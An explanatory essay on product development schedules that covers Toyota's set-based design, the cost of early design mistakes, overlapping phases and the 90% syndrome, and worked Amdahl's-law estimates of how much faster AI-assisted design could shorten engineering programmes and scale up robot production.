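Toyota's change of course is consistent with front-loading. Many of the additional prototypes were built early enough for engineers to correct faults before the company ordered its final tools. Thomke and Fujimoto had also recommended combining simulation with physical prototypes, because prototypes usually represent the finished product more accurately.

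### Keeping several designs open

Toyota front-loaded its development work, yet it often made decisions later than its competitors. Sobek's team calls Toyota's method *set-based concurrent engineering*. Engineers explore several possible designs in parallel and gradually drop the weaker ones. In the usual *point-based* approach, they pick one design early and keep changing it until it works.

One of Toyota's exhaust suppliers made 10 to 20 different exhausts for the first prototype of a car, and once made 50, while suppliers to Chrysler and Nissan made one. The Toyota supplier tested its exhausts on a borrowed engine and plotted how noise reduction varied with back pressure, the resistance an exhaust creates for the engine. Toyota could then use the curve to choose a good compromise between the two, and keep the results for the next car.

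Before settling a car's structure, Toyota's body engineers also designed and evaluated at least two versions of its key sections to suit different styling proposals. Chrysler's engineers studied only the most likely design in depth. Even after managers had approved the styling, Toyota kept about a centimetre of freedom in the car's main dimensions so that engineers could solve later problems.

Developing three designs in parallel takes up to three times the effort of developing one, but it can save time by greatly reducing the risk of having to start again. If each design independently has a 60 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4³, or 94 per cent. The benefit shrinks if the designs share a wrong assumption, such as the pump's misread pressure.

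Body design took several months less at Toyota than at Chrysler, and Sobek's team believes that sounder initial decisions were a major reason. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the official clock starts at management approval, and the two companies were not at the same point by then. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Second Toyota Paradox*, Toyota's engineers claimed that Chrysler's had worked twice as long before approval on the bodies of two car lines. If they were right, counting that work would make Chrysler look even slower. But Toyota still had a lot of computer data to correct after its own approval.

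Toyota also had unusually experienced engineers, and its chief engineers had great technical authority. Sobek's team says no single practice explains the company's success. Exhausts are relatively simple and cheap to prototype, so Toyota's suppliers may have made fewer versions of other parts.

### What an early mistake costs

Engineers often say that a change costs more the later it comes. Tan, Otto and Wood (2017), in *A Comparison of Design Decisions Made Early and Late in Development*, examined this belief in two drone programmes at a large aerospace company. The programmes took seven years and 275 person-years of work. The researchers used change requests, failure reports and review documents to identify 58 defects that had caused the drones to miss a requirement. They worked with the company's engineers to trace each defect to the decision that had caused it, and to count how many development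 activities would have to be redone to correct it.

A mistake made before the *concept freeze*, when the company fixed the basic design, caused far more rework than one made afterwards, mostly because engineers couldn't tell that the early decision was wrong until they tested the drone. By then, a lot of other work depended on that decision. Less work depended on a late decision, so changing it took little work even near the end of the programme.

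The next table uses Tan and colleagues' figures for how often defects occurred and how much rework each one caused. Unlike their totals, it excludes the original work.

| When engineers did the work | Activities | Share with a defect | Expected rework, in activities | Share of all rework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before concept freeze | 17 | 59% | 130 | 43% |
| From concept freeze to design freeze | 75 | 28% | 156 | 51% |
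| From design freeze to production approval | 27 | 22% | 17 | 6% |
| After production approval | 16 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

About an eighth of the activities came before the concept freeze, but they caused 43 per cent of the expected rework. Tan and colleagues say that early decisions account for 86 per cent of the cost. That figure is weak support for the rule of thumb that 80 per cent of a product's cost depends on early design, because it covers the 92 of 135 activities that came before the design freeze and includes the cost of doing the work the first time.

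The size of the penalty is also uncertain. According to the paper's summary, early decisions cost 5 times as much to change as later ones, but the main text gives 13 times. The 13 appears to be the average increase in rework when engineers found an early mistake in a later phase instead of immediately. The increase was 2.9 times in the phase after the concept freeze, 15.1 times after the design freeze and 12.0 times after production approval. On these figures, an early mistake took much more rework once the design was frozen, but waiting until after production approval did not increase the rework further.

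The method favours this result because it counts the activities between the wrong decision and the discovery of the fault. A small correction to a drawing and a month of testing each count as one activity, so the figures don't show how many weeks the company lost to each mistake. Some of the mistakes were clearly costly, though. The company left 9 of the 58 defects uncorrected because of the expense, and 13 of the other 49 needed new certification as well as new drawings.

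Many of the defects came from requirements that contradicted each other. In one case, the chosen payload was too heavy for the distance the drone had to fly. With a good enough estimate of the drone's weight and fuel use, engineers could have found that conflict by calculation before designing anything else.

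## Overlapping phases

The pump company ordered the mould only after finishing the housing drawings, and the order then waited six weeks in the toolroom's queue. If the company had reserved a place in the queue on the first day, the toolmaker would have been free just as the designers finished. The mould would have been ready at the end of week 10 instead of week 16, and the pump would have launched six weeks sooner.

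*Overlap*, also called concurrent engineering, means starting a later phase before the earlier phase that feeds it has finished. Reserving a place in the toolmaker's queue is a very safe kind of overlap, because nobody cuts steel until the drawings are final. To save more time, the company would have to let the toolmaker start cutting before then, and changes to the drawings could waste some of that work.

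### When an early start saves time

Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997), in *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, warn that overlapping phases as much as possible may raise costs and lower quality. They developed a model of when to overlap, which considers two phases at a time, an *upstream* phase that supplies information and a *downstream* phase that uses it. They applied the model to electronic pagers and car doors.

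The first question is how soon the upstream result settles, which Krishnan and colleagues call its *evolution*. Early on, a designer may know only that a wall will be between 3 and 6 mm thick. Evolution is fast if that range soon narrows almost to the final value, and slow if most of the narrowing happens at the end. The second question is how much downstream work a late change causes, which they call *sensitivity*. Sensitivity is low if a toolmaker can handle a big change in a day, and high if a small change means weeks of recutting.

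Suppose a company takes eight months to design a machine's casing and then nine months to make the tools for it, for a total of 17 months. If toolmaking starts three months before the design is finished and the design doesn't change after that, the tools are ready after 14 months. The next table adds the time for rework in four invented cases.

| Design settles | Late changes are | Share of design changed after toolmaking starts | Rework on tools (months) | Tools ready after (months) | Effect of overlap |
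|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Cheap | 10% | 0.25 | 14.25 | Saves 2.75 months |
| Early | Costly | 10% | 0.75 | 14.75 | Saves 2.25 months |
| Late | Cheap | 60% | 1.5 | 15.5 | Saves 1.5 months |
| Late | Costly | 60% | 4.5 | 18.5 | Loses 1.5 months |

Overlap saves time as long as the rework takes less time than the early start gained. In this example, it loses time only when the design settles late and changes require a lot of rework, the combination Krishnan and colleagues consider least suitable for overlap. In the third row, overlap saves time but adds a month and a half of toolroom work, which the company has to pay for.

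A shorter overlap could still help the company in the last row. Suppose the changes arrive at a steady rate, and each one costs more the longer the toolroom has been cutting. An overlap of x months then causes x²/2 months of rework, so the time saved is

x − x²/2

One month of overlap saves half a month, two months save nothing, and three months lose a month and a half.

The company could also divide up the information. According to *Optimizing overlap between testing and design in engineering product development processes* (Tahera, Eckert and Earl, 2013), Krishnan and colleagues recommend this in the worst case, since some parts of a design may settle sooner than the rest. The casing's outer size might be final months before its screw holes, and the toolmaker needs only the outer size to order a block of steel.

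### Working from an unfinished design

People who receive an early design need to know what might still change. *Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering* (Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer, 2002) quotes a comparison with a kitchen planner who starts from the architect's preliminary floor plans and will probably have to plan the kitchen twice. The planner expects the same floor plans as in the past, "just six months earlier", and doesn't realise that these may change.

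Terwiesch and colleagues distinguish between the precision of information and its stability. For example, a wall thickness of exactly 4.0 mm that may change next week is precise but unstable, while a promise that the wall will be between 3.5 and 5 mm is stable but imprecise. Toolmakers can work from the promised range by leaving extra metal wherever a dimension is uncertain and removing it later, because steel is much easier to cut away than to put back.

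Colleagues on the same project may disagree about how early the next phase can start. In *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, Ford and Sterman (2003) asked four people on a chip project they call Python how much of the design work could be done as the product definition progressed. The marketing representative and the product architect, who supplied the specifications, thought the designers could start when few specifications were ready. The design manager and a designer thought the designers needed most of them. Such differences had caused conflict and delay on earlier projects. An analyst who asks only the upstream team will therefore probably overestimate how much overlap is possible.

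Large programmes need a lot of coordination to overlap their phases. A working paper by Ford and Sterman (1999) compares two Boeing airliners. Boeing developed the 727-100 in the 1960s mostly one phase after another, and used overtime and ingenuity to handle changes that threatened the schedule. The later 777 had nine overlapping phases with eleven loops between them, and major assembly began before the product definition was 90 per cent complete. Boeing designed the whole aircraft on computers and set up a network of cross-functional teams to coordinate 4,000 engineers and 130,000 parts. The 777 was also a more complicated aircraft, which added to the coordination it needed.

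### Evidence from completed projects

By 1999, few studies of particular industries had shown statistically that overlap speeds projects up. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities* (Terwiesch and Loch, 1999) used regression to relate overlap to completion time in 140 completed projects from several electronics industries around the world. Projects benefited more from overlap if they could resolve uncertainty early, which supports Krishnan and colleagues' first condition, that the upstream result should settle soon.

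According to Tahera and colleagues, the study also found that testing seemed to cause delay in projects that resolved their uncertainty quickly. A likely reason is that a test takes just as long even when the engineers already know most of what it could reveal.

Eisenhardt and Tabrizi's "compression" strategy, which included overlap, fits this pattern. It was associated with faster projects only in mature parts of the computer industry, where engineers probably knew more of the answers beforehand. The result doesn't show how much overlap contributed, because the strategy had other parts too.

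The car programmes of the 1980s suggest that overlap by itself does not explain much of the difference in development time. By Clark and colleagues' measure, the American programmes overlapped their engineering stages almost as much as the Japanese ones, yet took 19 months longer. The European programmes overlapped much less than the American ones and took about the same time.

Companies that overlap phases usually change other things too, which makes the effect of overlap hard to isolate. In *An Evaluation of Research on Integrated Product Development*, Gerwin and Barrowman (2002) pooled the results of studies of a broader approach that combines overlap with measures such as cross-functional teams, shared tools and less specialised jobs. Their meta-analysis covered outcomes including development time and product failure rates. Only some features of the approach were related to performance,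 and other factors may have affected how strongly. Gerwin and Barrowman also criticise how researchers defined and measured these features, and the researchers' choice of performance goals.

Theory is also a limited guide, because most research on project scheduling leaves out loops, in which a late result sends earlier work back. *The cost of speed* points out that overlap has different effects on time and cost when such loops can occur.

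An average saving for electronics would not apply to a car body, whose press dies are slow and expensive to make. An analyst has to estimate evolution and sensitivity for each pair of phases, for example by counting how many drawings for earlier products changed after the toolroom started work.

### Projects that stay 90 per cent complete

Ford and Sterman call it the *90% syndrome* when a project reaches about 90 per cent completion on schedule, then stalls and takes about twice as long as planned. A manager at one company told them that its average product took 225 per cent of the projected time. They also give the records of two chip projects, though neither had quite reached 90 per cent by its deadline.

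| Project | Planned length (weeks) | Reported progress at the deadline | Actual length (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rattlesnake | 34 | 79% | 81 |
| Python | 39 | 73% | 69 |

Rattlesnake's schedule allowed for one prototype and no repeated work. Tests of the first prototype revealed major problems, and tests of the second revealed more, so the team had to go back to the design twice. Python stayed close to its schedule until week 20, but its progress later slowed from 1.8 per cent a week to 0.9.

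These delays don't prove that overlap wasted time. Python's developers said that its plan assumed little or no rework, and Rattlesnake's plan assumed none. Projects with such plans would probably have run late even without overlapping phases.

Ford and Sterman built a simulation to find out what overlap contributes. It works like Cooper's rework cycle but has several phases that pass work to each other. Each phase completes its tasks, checks them and releases them, often in large packages. If the checks miss a fault, the next phase builds on the faulty work. For example, when a tester finds a short circuit in a prototype chip, the designers have to correct and recheck the design, and others then have to redo the layout and masks and make and test a new prototype. With more overlap, downstream phases do more of their work before anyone can find the fault, so more of the reported progress is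 false.

The researchers then varied the amount of overlap in the Python model. With 50 per cent more overlap, a phase that could previously have done half its work by a certain point could do three-quarters. This shortened the project by 22 per cent. Another 50 per cent shortened it by only 6 per cent more, and further increases made almost no difference.

The errors left in the finished product rose from 5 to 6.7 per cent of the project's tasks with the first increase in overlap. Total work fell from 1.55 to 1.27 times the project's scope, although more overlap might be expected to cause more rework. Ford and Sterman's explanation is that errors were found later, in phases further from their source, so each correction had to pass through more phases. The project apparently went through fewer rounds of correction before it ended, and some of the errors reached the customer.

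Ford and Sterman warn in their abstract that more overlap makes schedules worse, but in these simulations it never lengthened the project. The loss of quality also depends partly on their assumption that people find fewer errors as overlap increases. They based this on interviews in which engineers described skipping or shortening their checks, so the direction of the effect is plausible even if the exact figures are not reliable.

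Some problems stay hidden because people conceal them. According to Ford and Sterman's working paper, engineers often have an incentive to hide errors from managers and other teams, because they want their own phase to look on schedule. They hope another team will have to admit a problem first, since the resulting delay would give them time to fix their own error before they have to reveal it. If two teams are each three weeks behind and each is waiting for the other to admit it, the official schedule will show no delay.

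Concealment does more harm when phases overlap, because other people are already using the faulty work. In the working paper's simulations, which combine concealment with overlapping phases, concealment makes the 90% syndrome worse. If a manager punishes the first team to report a problem, teams will probably wait longer to report the next one.

### Tests of designs that have already changed

When companies shorten their design-build-test cycles, one cycle may begin before the previous one has finished. McCarthy's MIT doctoral thesis, *Phantom Work* (2008), simulated how this affects a project's time, cost and quality. Engineers often miss or ignore what they could have learned from a test. The shorter cycles can also create "phantom errors" and unnecessary rework, because different parts of the design change at different speeds.

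The pump could easily have such an error. Suppose the motor team moves a mounting hole, and the housing team updates its drawing to match. The prototype shop has already made the old housing but receives the new motor. The two don't fit, so a technician reports a fault that isn't in the current drawings. If an engineer then changes the housing drawing to match the old hole, the false report will have caused a real mismatch between the drawings.

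Frequent tests also find real errors sooner, so building fewer prototypes is not necessarily better. McCarthy therefore studied how often and when a project should build and test a complete product. At a minimum, the tester needs to know which version of each part is in the prototype, and the designers need time to use the results before they release the next version.

### Redesigning while a test is still running

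Companies sometimes overlap phases even when, in theory, they shouldn't. At the British diesel engine maker, redesign often starts before testing ends, and much of this overlap is unplanned, according to *A method for improving overlapping of testing and design* (Tahera, Earl and Eckert, 2017). To stay on schedule, the company has to order parts for the next round of testing even when the current round is running late.

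A long test can be a poor source of early information. Designers refine a value gradually, but a test may not show whether the value was right until near the end. Tahera and colleagues describe a test that repeatedly heats and cools an engine to see whether the cylinder head cracks. Each cycle takes seven minutes and the engine must complete at least 8,500, which is about 41 days of running. The test takes 57 days in all, presumably because of stops for measurements and inspections.

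Two experienced engineers estimated that this test shows little in its first 28 days. They would not start the redesign before then, and starting on day 28 might mean up to 14 days of rework. The redesign takes about eight weeks, or 56 days. Waiting for the 57-day test to finish would take 57 + 56 = 113 days in total, while starting on day 28 would take up to 28 + 56 + 14 = 98 days. Overlap would save 15 days even with the full 14 days of rework.

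The saving depends heavily on the 14 days of rework. According to the paper, this much rework would double the length of the redesign, but adding 14 days would not double a redesign of eight weeks. If a crack in the last week did double it, the overlapped programme would take 140 days, 27 more than waiting.

Tahera and colleagues propose running a simulation alongside the physical test. Engineers would build the simulation from the first 28 days of measurements, spend a week adjusting it to new daily results and then simulate the remaining cycles in about a day. They could start the redesign on day 36 with a good prediction of how the test would end. If the redesign needed no rework, they would finish on day 92, only six days sooner than if they had started on day 28. The main benefit would be avoiding up to two weeks of rework and the risk of ordering the wrong parts.

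These figures are the engineers' estimates of how the method would work, not results from using it. The engineers trusted the simulation because the company had run most of its test procedures for many years. The simulation would be harder to trust for a new kind of engine, and some parts, such as seals, may be too complicated to simulate accurately or quickly enough.

### What faster thinking changes

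Faster design work saves less calendar time when it already overlaps with something slow. Halving the time spent designing the pump's housing would have brought the original launch forward by three weeks. If the company had reserved its place in the toolroom's queue on the first day, the same improvement would have saved nothing, because the designers would have finished after three weeks but the toolmaker still wouldn't have been free until the end of week 6.

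In the casing example, the time saved by faster design depends on the kind of overlap. Suppose engineers design the casing twice as fast but make the same changes, and the toolroom starts when the same amount of design is done as before. Without overlap, the tools are ready four months sooner. With a three-month overlap and a design that settles early, with changes that require little rework, they are ready only about 2.6 months sooner, because the last three months of design already overlapped with toolmaking. If the engineers work faster only during those three months, the tools are ready about four days sooner.

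Faster design helps most in the programme where overlap was a mistake because the design settles late and changes are costly. Doubling the design speed there makes the tools ready 4.75 months sooner, more than the four months of design time it removes. Rework falls from 4.5 months to 2.25 because the changes reach the toolroom when it has cut less steel. Even with the faster design, the tools would be ready three weeks sooner if the company waited for the final design instead of overlapping the phases.

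Better information could also make an early start safer. An AI system could estimate which dimensions are likely to change, send the toolmaker a range for each one, and warn everyone who has used a dimension if it changes. That would reduce rework even if the design took just as long. It would help less when engineers conceal problems, because the system can't pass on what they haven't recorded.

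If designers think faster but the prototype shop doesn't speed up too, phantom errors can become more common. Suppose a prototype takes eight weeks to build. If designers revise the product every four weeks, the prototype is two versions out of date when testing begins. If they revise the product every week, the prototype is eight versions out of date. The designers could avoid this by holding back changes that don't affect the test, or by testing the new versions in simulation first.

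### Signs of too much overlap

A schedule shows how much the phases overlap, but not whether they overlap too much. The people doing the work may be the first to notice when they do. A programme manager at a large manufacturer told Ford and Sterman that the company often put parts from an early prototype into a later one: "There's no getting around it as long as we have to go fast." Engineers there also said that they postponed their analysis of how parts might fail, or did it less thoroughly.

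Another sign is that the same problems keep returning. Yassine, Joglekar and colleagues call this *design churn* in *Information hiding in product development*. Teams work on separate parts of a product and exchange information at different times, so each misses some of the others' changes until the parts come together. Progress then swings between on schedule and behind, which makes a single progress report misleading.

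Each of these signs can have another cause, so the next table lists the records an analyst could check.

| Sign | What to check | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Old parts in new prototypes | Part versions in the prototype and in the current drawings | A supplier delivered late |
| Checks postponed until after a build | Dates of failure analyses and prototype builds | Too few specialists |
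| The same problem opened repeatedly | Linked change orders for the same part | Nobody found the real cause the first time |
| Tests still running after the review they were meant to inform | Test end dates and review dates | A broken test rig |
| Faults that the current drawings don't contain | The version that each fault report refers to | A part made incorrectly |

The analyst can then compare the time gained with the time lost. For toolmaking, the gain is the number of weeks between its start and the final release of the drawings. The loss is the number of weeks the toolroom spent redoing work because of changes in that period, counting only weeks that delayed the finish. If a toolroom started 10 weeks early and then needed 12 weeks to recut the tools, the early start delayed the product by two weeks, even though the toolmakers were busy the whole time.

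## Estimating how far faster thinking would shorten a programme

The pump's engineers spent six of the programme's 38 weeks designing the housing and impeller. Designing twice as fast would have cut the programme to 35 weeks, so it would have run about 1.09 times faster. An analyst can make the same estimate for any programme. If engineers spend a fraction f of the critical path thinking, and they start to think s times faster, the programme runs

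1/((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster, as long as nothing else changes. For the pump, f is 6/38, or 0.16, and s is 2.

Computer architects call this formula Amdahl's law. As thinking gets faster, f/s approaches zero, so the result cannot exceed 1/(1 − f). The next table shows how many times faster a programme runs.

| Share of critical path spent thinking | Thinking twice as fast | Thinking ten times as fast | Thinking takes no time |
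|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

Unless thinking takes up most of the critical path, making it a thousand times faster shortens a programme only slightly more than making it ten times faster. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives the example of a research project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 per cent of the time. Doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5 per cent.

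### Where the published shares come from

The result depends mostly on f, and the published estimates of f are weak. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy suggests that AI could address "perhaps 30%" of what holds back commercial aviation, so even perfect AI would make progress only about 1.4 times as fast. For pure mathematics, Duraisamy suggests 90%, which would allow a tenfold speed-up.

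Duraisamy offers these shares for the sake of argument, without data. In aviation, the other 70 per cent includes retraining pilots and replacing whole fleets, which airlines do after a new aircraft is finished. The 30 per cent therefore applies to change across an industry, and the share for developing one aircraft could be quite different. Duraisamy also accepts that the shares could change once AI becomes capable enough.

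The contrast between fields fits what has happened since. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has solved open problems in mathematics, but that drug discovery and experimental biology have not sped up nearly as much.

For chip design, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, use data on how software developers spend their time, and say that no comparable data exists for chip designers. A 2019 study of 5,928 developers at Microsoft found that they spent about 44 per cent of their working time on coding, fixing bugs, testing, reviewing code and writing documentation. If AI made those tasks ten times faster, the developers would get 1.66 times as much done.

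The 44 per cent is a share of a developer's working day, not of a critical path. It leaves out the time jobs spend waiting, and a chip company also has to wait for its factory. If designers' working time makes up half of a chip's critical path, and they divide their days as the developers did, then f is 0.22 and the programme runs only 1.25 times faster. But the estimate could also be too low, because it assumes AI saves none of the time the developers spent on meetings, email and helping colleagues.

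Wang assumes that f is 20 per cent and that this part of the work becomes 20 times faster, which gives an overall speed-up of 1.235. Wang says these figures illustrate the formula and are not an estimate of how chip designers spend their time.

| Source | Share, f | Thinking faster by, s | Speed-up | Basis for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duraisamy, aviation | 30% | No limit | 1.4 | Author's judgement |
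| Lee and colleagues, chips | 44% | 10 | 1.66 | Software developers' working time |
| Wang, chips | 20% | 20 | 1.235 | Chosen as an illustration |

Wang also works out scenarios in which each stage speeds up by a different amount. For a custom chip, from specification to a fully tested device, design and verification together account for half of the original time and manufacturing for a fifth. In the central scenario, design becomes four times faster, verification twice as fast and manufacturing only 3 per cent faster. The whole project then runs 1.47 times faster, compared with 1.16 times in the pessimistic scenario and 2.0 times in the optimistic one. Wang acknowledges that both the shares and the speedups are made up. The scenarios leave the number of manufacturing rounds unchanged, although Wang thinks avoiding a repeated round could save more time than speeding up any one stage.

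### Why a single share misleads

The formula overestimates the speedup if the analyst takes f from hours of labour. Making the pump's controller team ten times faster would not shorten the programme, because the controller was off the critical path. But the controller took 40 per cent of the labour, so the formula with an f of 0.4 gives a speedup of 1.56 times.

The formula's estimate is too low if faster thinking also shortens other parts of the schedule. An hour spent checking the pump's pressure rating would have saved nine weeks of rework, but an analyst using the formula would count most of those weeks as part of 1 − f, the share of the schedule treated as unaffected by faster thinking.

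Engineers could also use the extra speed to reduce errors. If they worked ten times faster, they could check every drawing three times and still finish well ahead of the old schedule, though whatever made them miss a fault the first time could make them miss it again.

### A 40-month example

It is better to estimate the effect on each part of the schedule separately. In the invented example below, a company takes 40 months and three build-test cycles of equal length to develop a machine. Every month in the table is on the critical path, and each column adds one change to the column before it.

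| Months | Original | Thinking ten times faster | Waiting cut by 90% | Two cycles instead of three | Approval paperwork ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design work | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Design jobs waiting for engineers | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Build | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Test | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Approval | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Total | 40 | 35.5 | 27.4 | 20.7 | 18.0 |
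| Speed-up | – | 1.13 | 1.46 | 1.93 | 2.22 |

The simple formula covers only the first change. Design work takes up an eighth of the programme, so doing it ten times faster saves only 4.5 months.

Cutting the waiting saves another 8.1 months. Engineers who worked ten times faster on the same number of jobs would remove nearly all of the waiting, according to the queueing formula. The example assumes a cut of only 90 per cent because some extra jobs would probably arrive.

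The third change saves 6.7 months and depends on better as well as faster thinking. The engineers have to use calculation or simulation to find the faults that the first or second prototype would otherwise have revealed. Each remaining prototype takes as long to build and test as before.

Finally, half of the approval time is paperwork, such as writing and reading documents. Making that half ten times faster saves 2.7 months. The other three months are required waiting periods and meetings.

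In symbols, the new length of the programme is

D/s + rW + (m/n)(B + E) + P/s + R

D is the time spent on design work, W is the time spent waiting, and r is the share of the waiting that remains. B and E are the times spent building and testing, n is the old number of cycles, and m is the new number. P is the time spent on approval paperwork, and R is the time the rest of the approval takes. With the numbers from the example, the total is 5/10 + 0.1 × 9 + ⅔ × 20 + 3/10 + 3 = 18.0 months.

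People are thinking, about either the design or the paperwork, for 8 of the original 40 months, or 20 per cent. Most of the saving in this example comes from the rest of the time, when nobody was thinking about the product. An analyst using the simple formula with thinking ten times faster would therefore have to set f to 61 per cent to get 18 months.

### The assumptions that matter most

The next table starts from the 18-month result and changes one assumption at a time.

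| Changed assumption | Total months |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0 |
| Thinking is a hundred times faster | 17.3 |
| Thinking is only twice as fast, with the same cut in waiting | 21.2 |
| Waiting falls by half | 21.6 |
| Waiting doesn't fall | 26.1 |
| The company still needs three cycles | 24.7 |
| The company needs only one cycle | 11.4 |
| Each build takes half as long | 14.0 |
| Approval takes as long as before | 20.7 |

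The number of cycles and the time spent waiting affect the estimate most. Raising the speed of thinking from ten times an engineer's to a hundred times saves less than a month. Checking how long design jobs wait and why the last few products needed extra prototypes would therefore be more useful than debating which of those speeds AI will reach.

The estimate of 6.7 months for an avoided cycle could easily be wrong, because a later cycle can be much shorter than the first, as it was for the pump. If the avoided cycle would have taken only three months, the programme takes 21.7 months instead of 18. The engineers may also fail to avoid the third cycle. If there is an even chance that they will need it, the average saving is half of the 6.7 months, and the programme takes an average of 21.4 months.

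Build times are not entirely fixed either. Blekhman describes a San Francisco start-up, Capable, which announced a laboratory that can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Four of its platform's six modules are for making the compound, checking its quality and testing it in cells and mice. Blekhman points out that the company got its speed largely by rebuilding these physical steps. A hardware company could do something similar by buying its own mould-making machines, but faster thinking by AI alone would not provide them.

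If thinking is ten times faster but the waiting, the cycles and the approval stay as they were, the programme takes 35.5 months. If thinking is still ten times faster, but the company needs only one cycle and each build takes half as long, it takes 9.4 months. The same improvement in thinking could therefore make this programme anywhere from 1.1 to 4.3 times faster, depending on the other assumptions.

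These totals assume that the parts happen one after another. Any overlap between design and building would reduce the savings from faster design.

### What could use up the gain

A company may produce more designs than it can test. Wang gives a simple condition for keeping up:

λqC/m < 1

λ is the number of designs that engineers produce each week, q is the share they send for testing, C is the number of weeks each test takes and m is the number of test rigs. Suppose a company has four rigs and each test takes two weeks. At 1.5 designs a week, it can test every design and keep the rigs 75 per cent busy. At 15 designs a week, it can test at most 13 per cent of them. The engineers have to reject the rest without a physical test, so the benefit of the extra designs depends on how well they choose.

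In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. According to Hall, 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44 per cent said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

The scientists estimated their own time savings, and they came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Most of them did not report a larger backlog. A larger backlog also has an advantage, because a laboratory with more ideas than it can test can choose the best ones. But Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists spent most of the saved time on more research, so the reported saving of seven hours a week doesn't show that any project finished sooner.

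Checking AI output takes up some of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall that 46 per cent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time on checking. If the engineers in the 40-month programme spent a quarter of their 4.5 saved months on checking, the first change would shorten the programme to 36.6 months instead of 35.5.

Companies may also use faster thinking to attempt more ambitious products. If the company in the example adds enough new features to need a third cycle again, the programme takes 24.7 months instead of 18. Customers get a better machine, but an analyst who looks only at lead times will see a smaller improvement.

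Suppliers limit the gain if they keep working as they did before. Suppose orders spend four of the eight remaining build months waiting in suppliers' queues. If suppliers also used AI and cut that waiting time by 90 per cent, the programme would take 14.4 months. But if every customer designs faster and sends more orders to the same toolmakers, the queues could grow. A company may therefore gain more by speeding up alone than it would if its whole industry sped up too.

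Estimates of research output need the same care, because higher output does not necessarily shorten lead time. A team that completes twice as many projects a year may be running twice as many at once, each taking as long as before. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions and includes scenarios for how far AI could speed up research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the estimated gain is about twofold in computational fields with current technology and at most 16-fold, with laboratory work limiting the gain in biology and chemistry.

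### A year or two to a new technology

The same assumptions underlie a larger dispute over how quickly very capable AI could change the physical world. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent technologies far faster than people could. She thinks they would probably take a year or two to develop things like molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that approach the speed of light. Denain and Ho, who quote this forecast in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), find it plausible that AI systems could soon far surpass human experts, but they question whether a shortage of skilled workers is the main obstacle to such technologies.

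This part of the dispute is about developing a first product, so it depends on how many physical cycles the product needs and how long each one takes. Two years allows four six-month cycles or about a hundred one-week cycles. Four might be enough if AI could work out nearly everything in advance, but even a hundred might be too few if each experiment reveals something nobody could have calculated.

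Build-and-test cycles could be very short for tiny machines. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* notes that small objects are generally faster to build and bacteria multiply faster than larger organisms. A large spacecraft would presumably take much longer. Running many experiments in parallel would help in both cases, but only with questions that don't depend on the result of an earlier experiment.

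In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said she expects AI in the early 2030s to beat the best human experts at any job that can be done remotely on a computer. She said people could then build robotic equipment under its direction, and within a year or two AI might be running the factories that make its own chips, though she is very unsure how hard this would be.

### From the first product to the millionth

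After developing a robot, a company still has to manufacture it in large numbers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says he thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots that are easy to repair. His example is a delivery robot that worked well six years ago and still isn't everywhere.

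Cotra and Timothy Lee disagree about when AI systems could sustain themselves and expand without any human labour. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. She suspects that poor control software is the main thing holding humanoid robots back, and better AI could fix that. Lee doubts that the robots' hands are good enough, and he also expects problems with wear and repairs. If he is right, engineers will have to run robots until they break, redesign them and run them again, and each cycle is slow.

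In Forethought's article, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast production could grow with existing physical technology and plentiful AI labour. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about half as much value as their factories and equipment were worth. If all of that output were new factories and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could make this doubling two to four times faster.

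Forethought's other calculation starts with a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as an average worker, would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories raises this to one or two years, and cheaper AI labour might then halve it. Forethought gives a doubling time of around a year in the main text, but "a few years" at one point in the appendix. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

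Both calculations compare values, so we can learn little from them about how long it takes to build a factory. Suppose that each factory produces its own value in new factories every year. The stock of factories would double in about 8 months if each new factory started work immediately, about 15 months if it took a year to build, and about 20 months if it took two years. A fixed construction time slows growth but doesn't stop it, because companies can build many factories at the same time.

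Davidson and Hadshar's figures are closer to Timothy Lee's than they look. Growing from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes a little over 13 doublings, so at one doubling a year it takes about 13 years, well within Lee's range. The estimates differ because Davidson and Hadshar expect production to get easier with experience, so that growth becomes twice as fast after every one to five doublings. If growth became twice as fast after every three doublings, the same increase would take less than six years.

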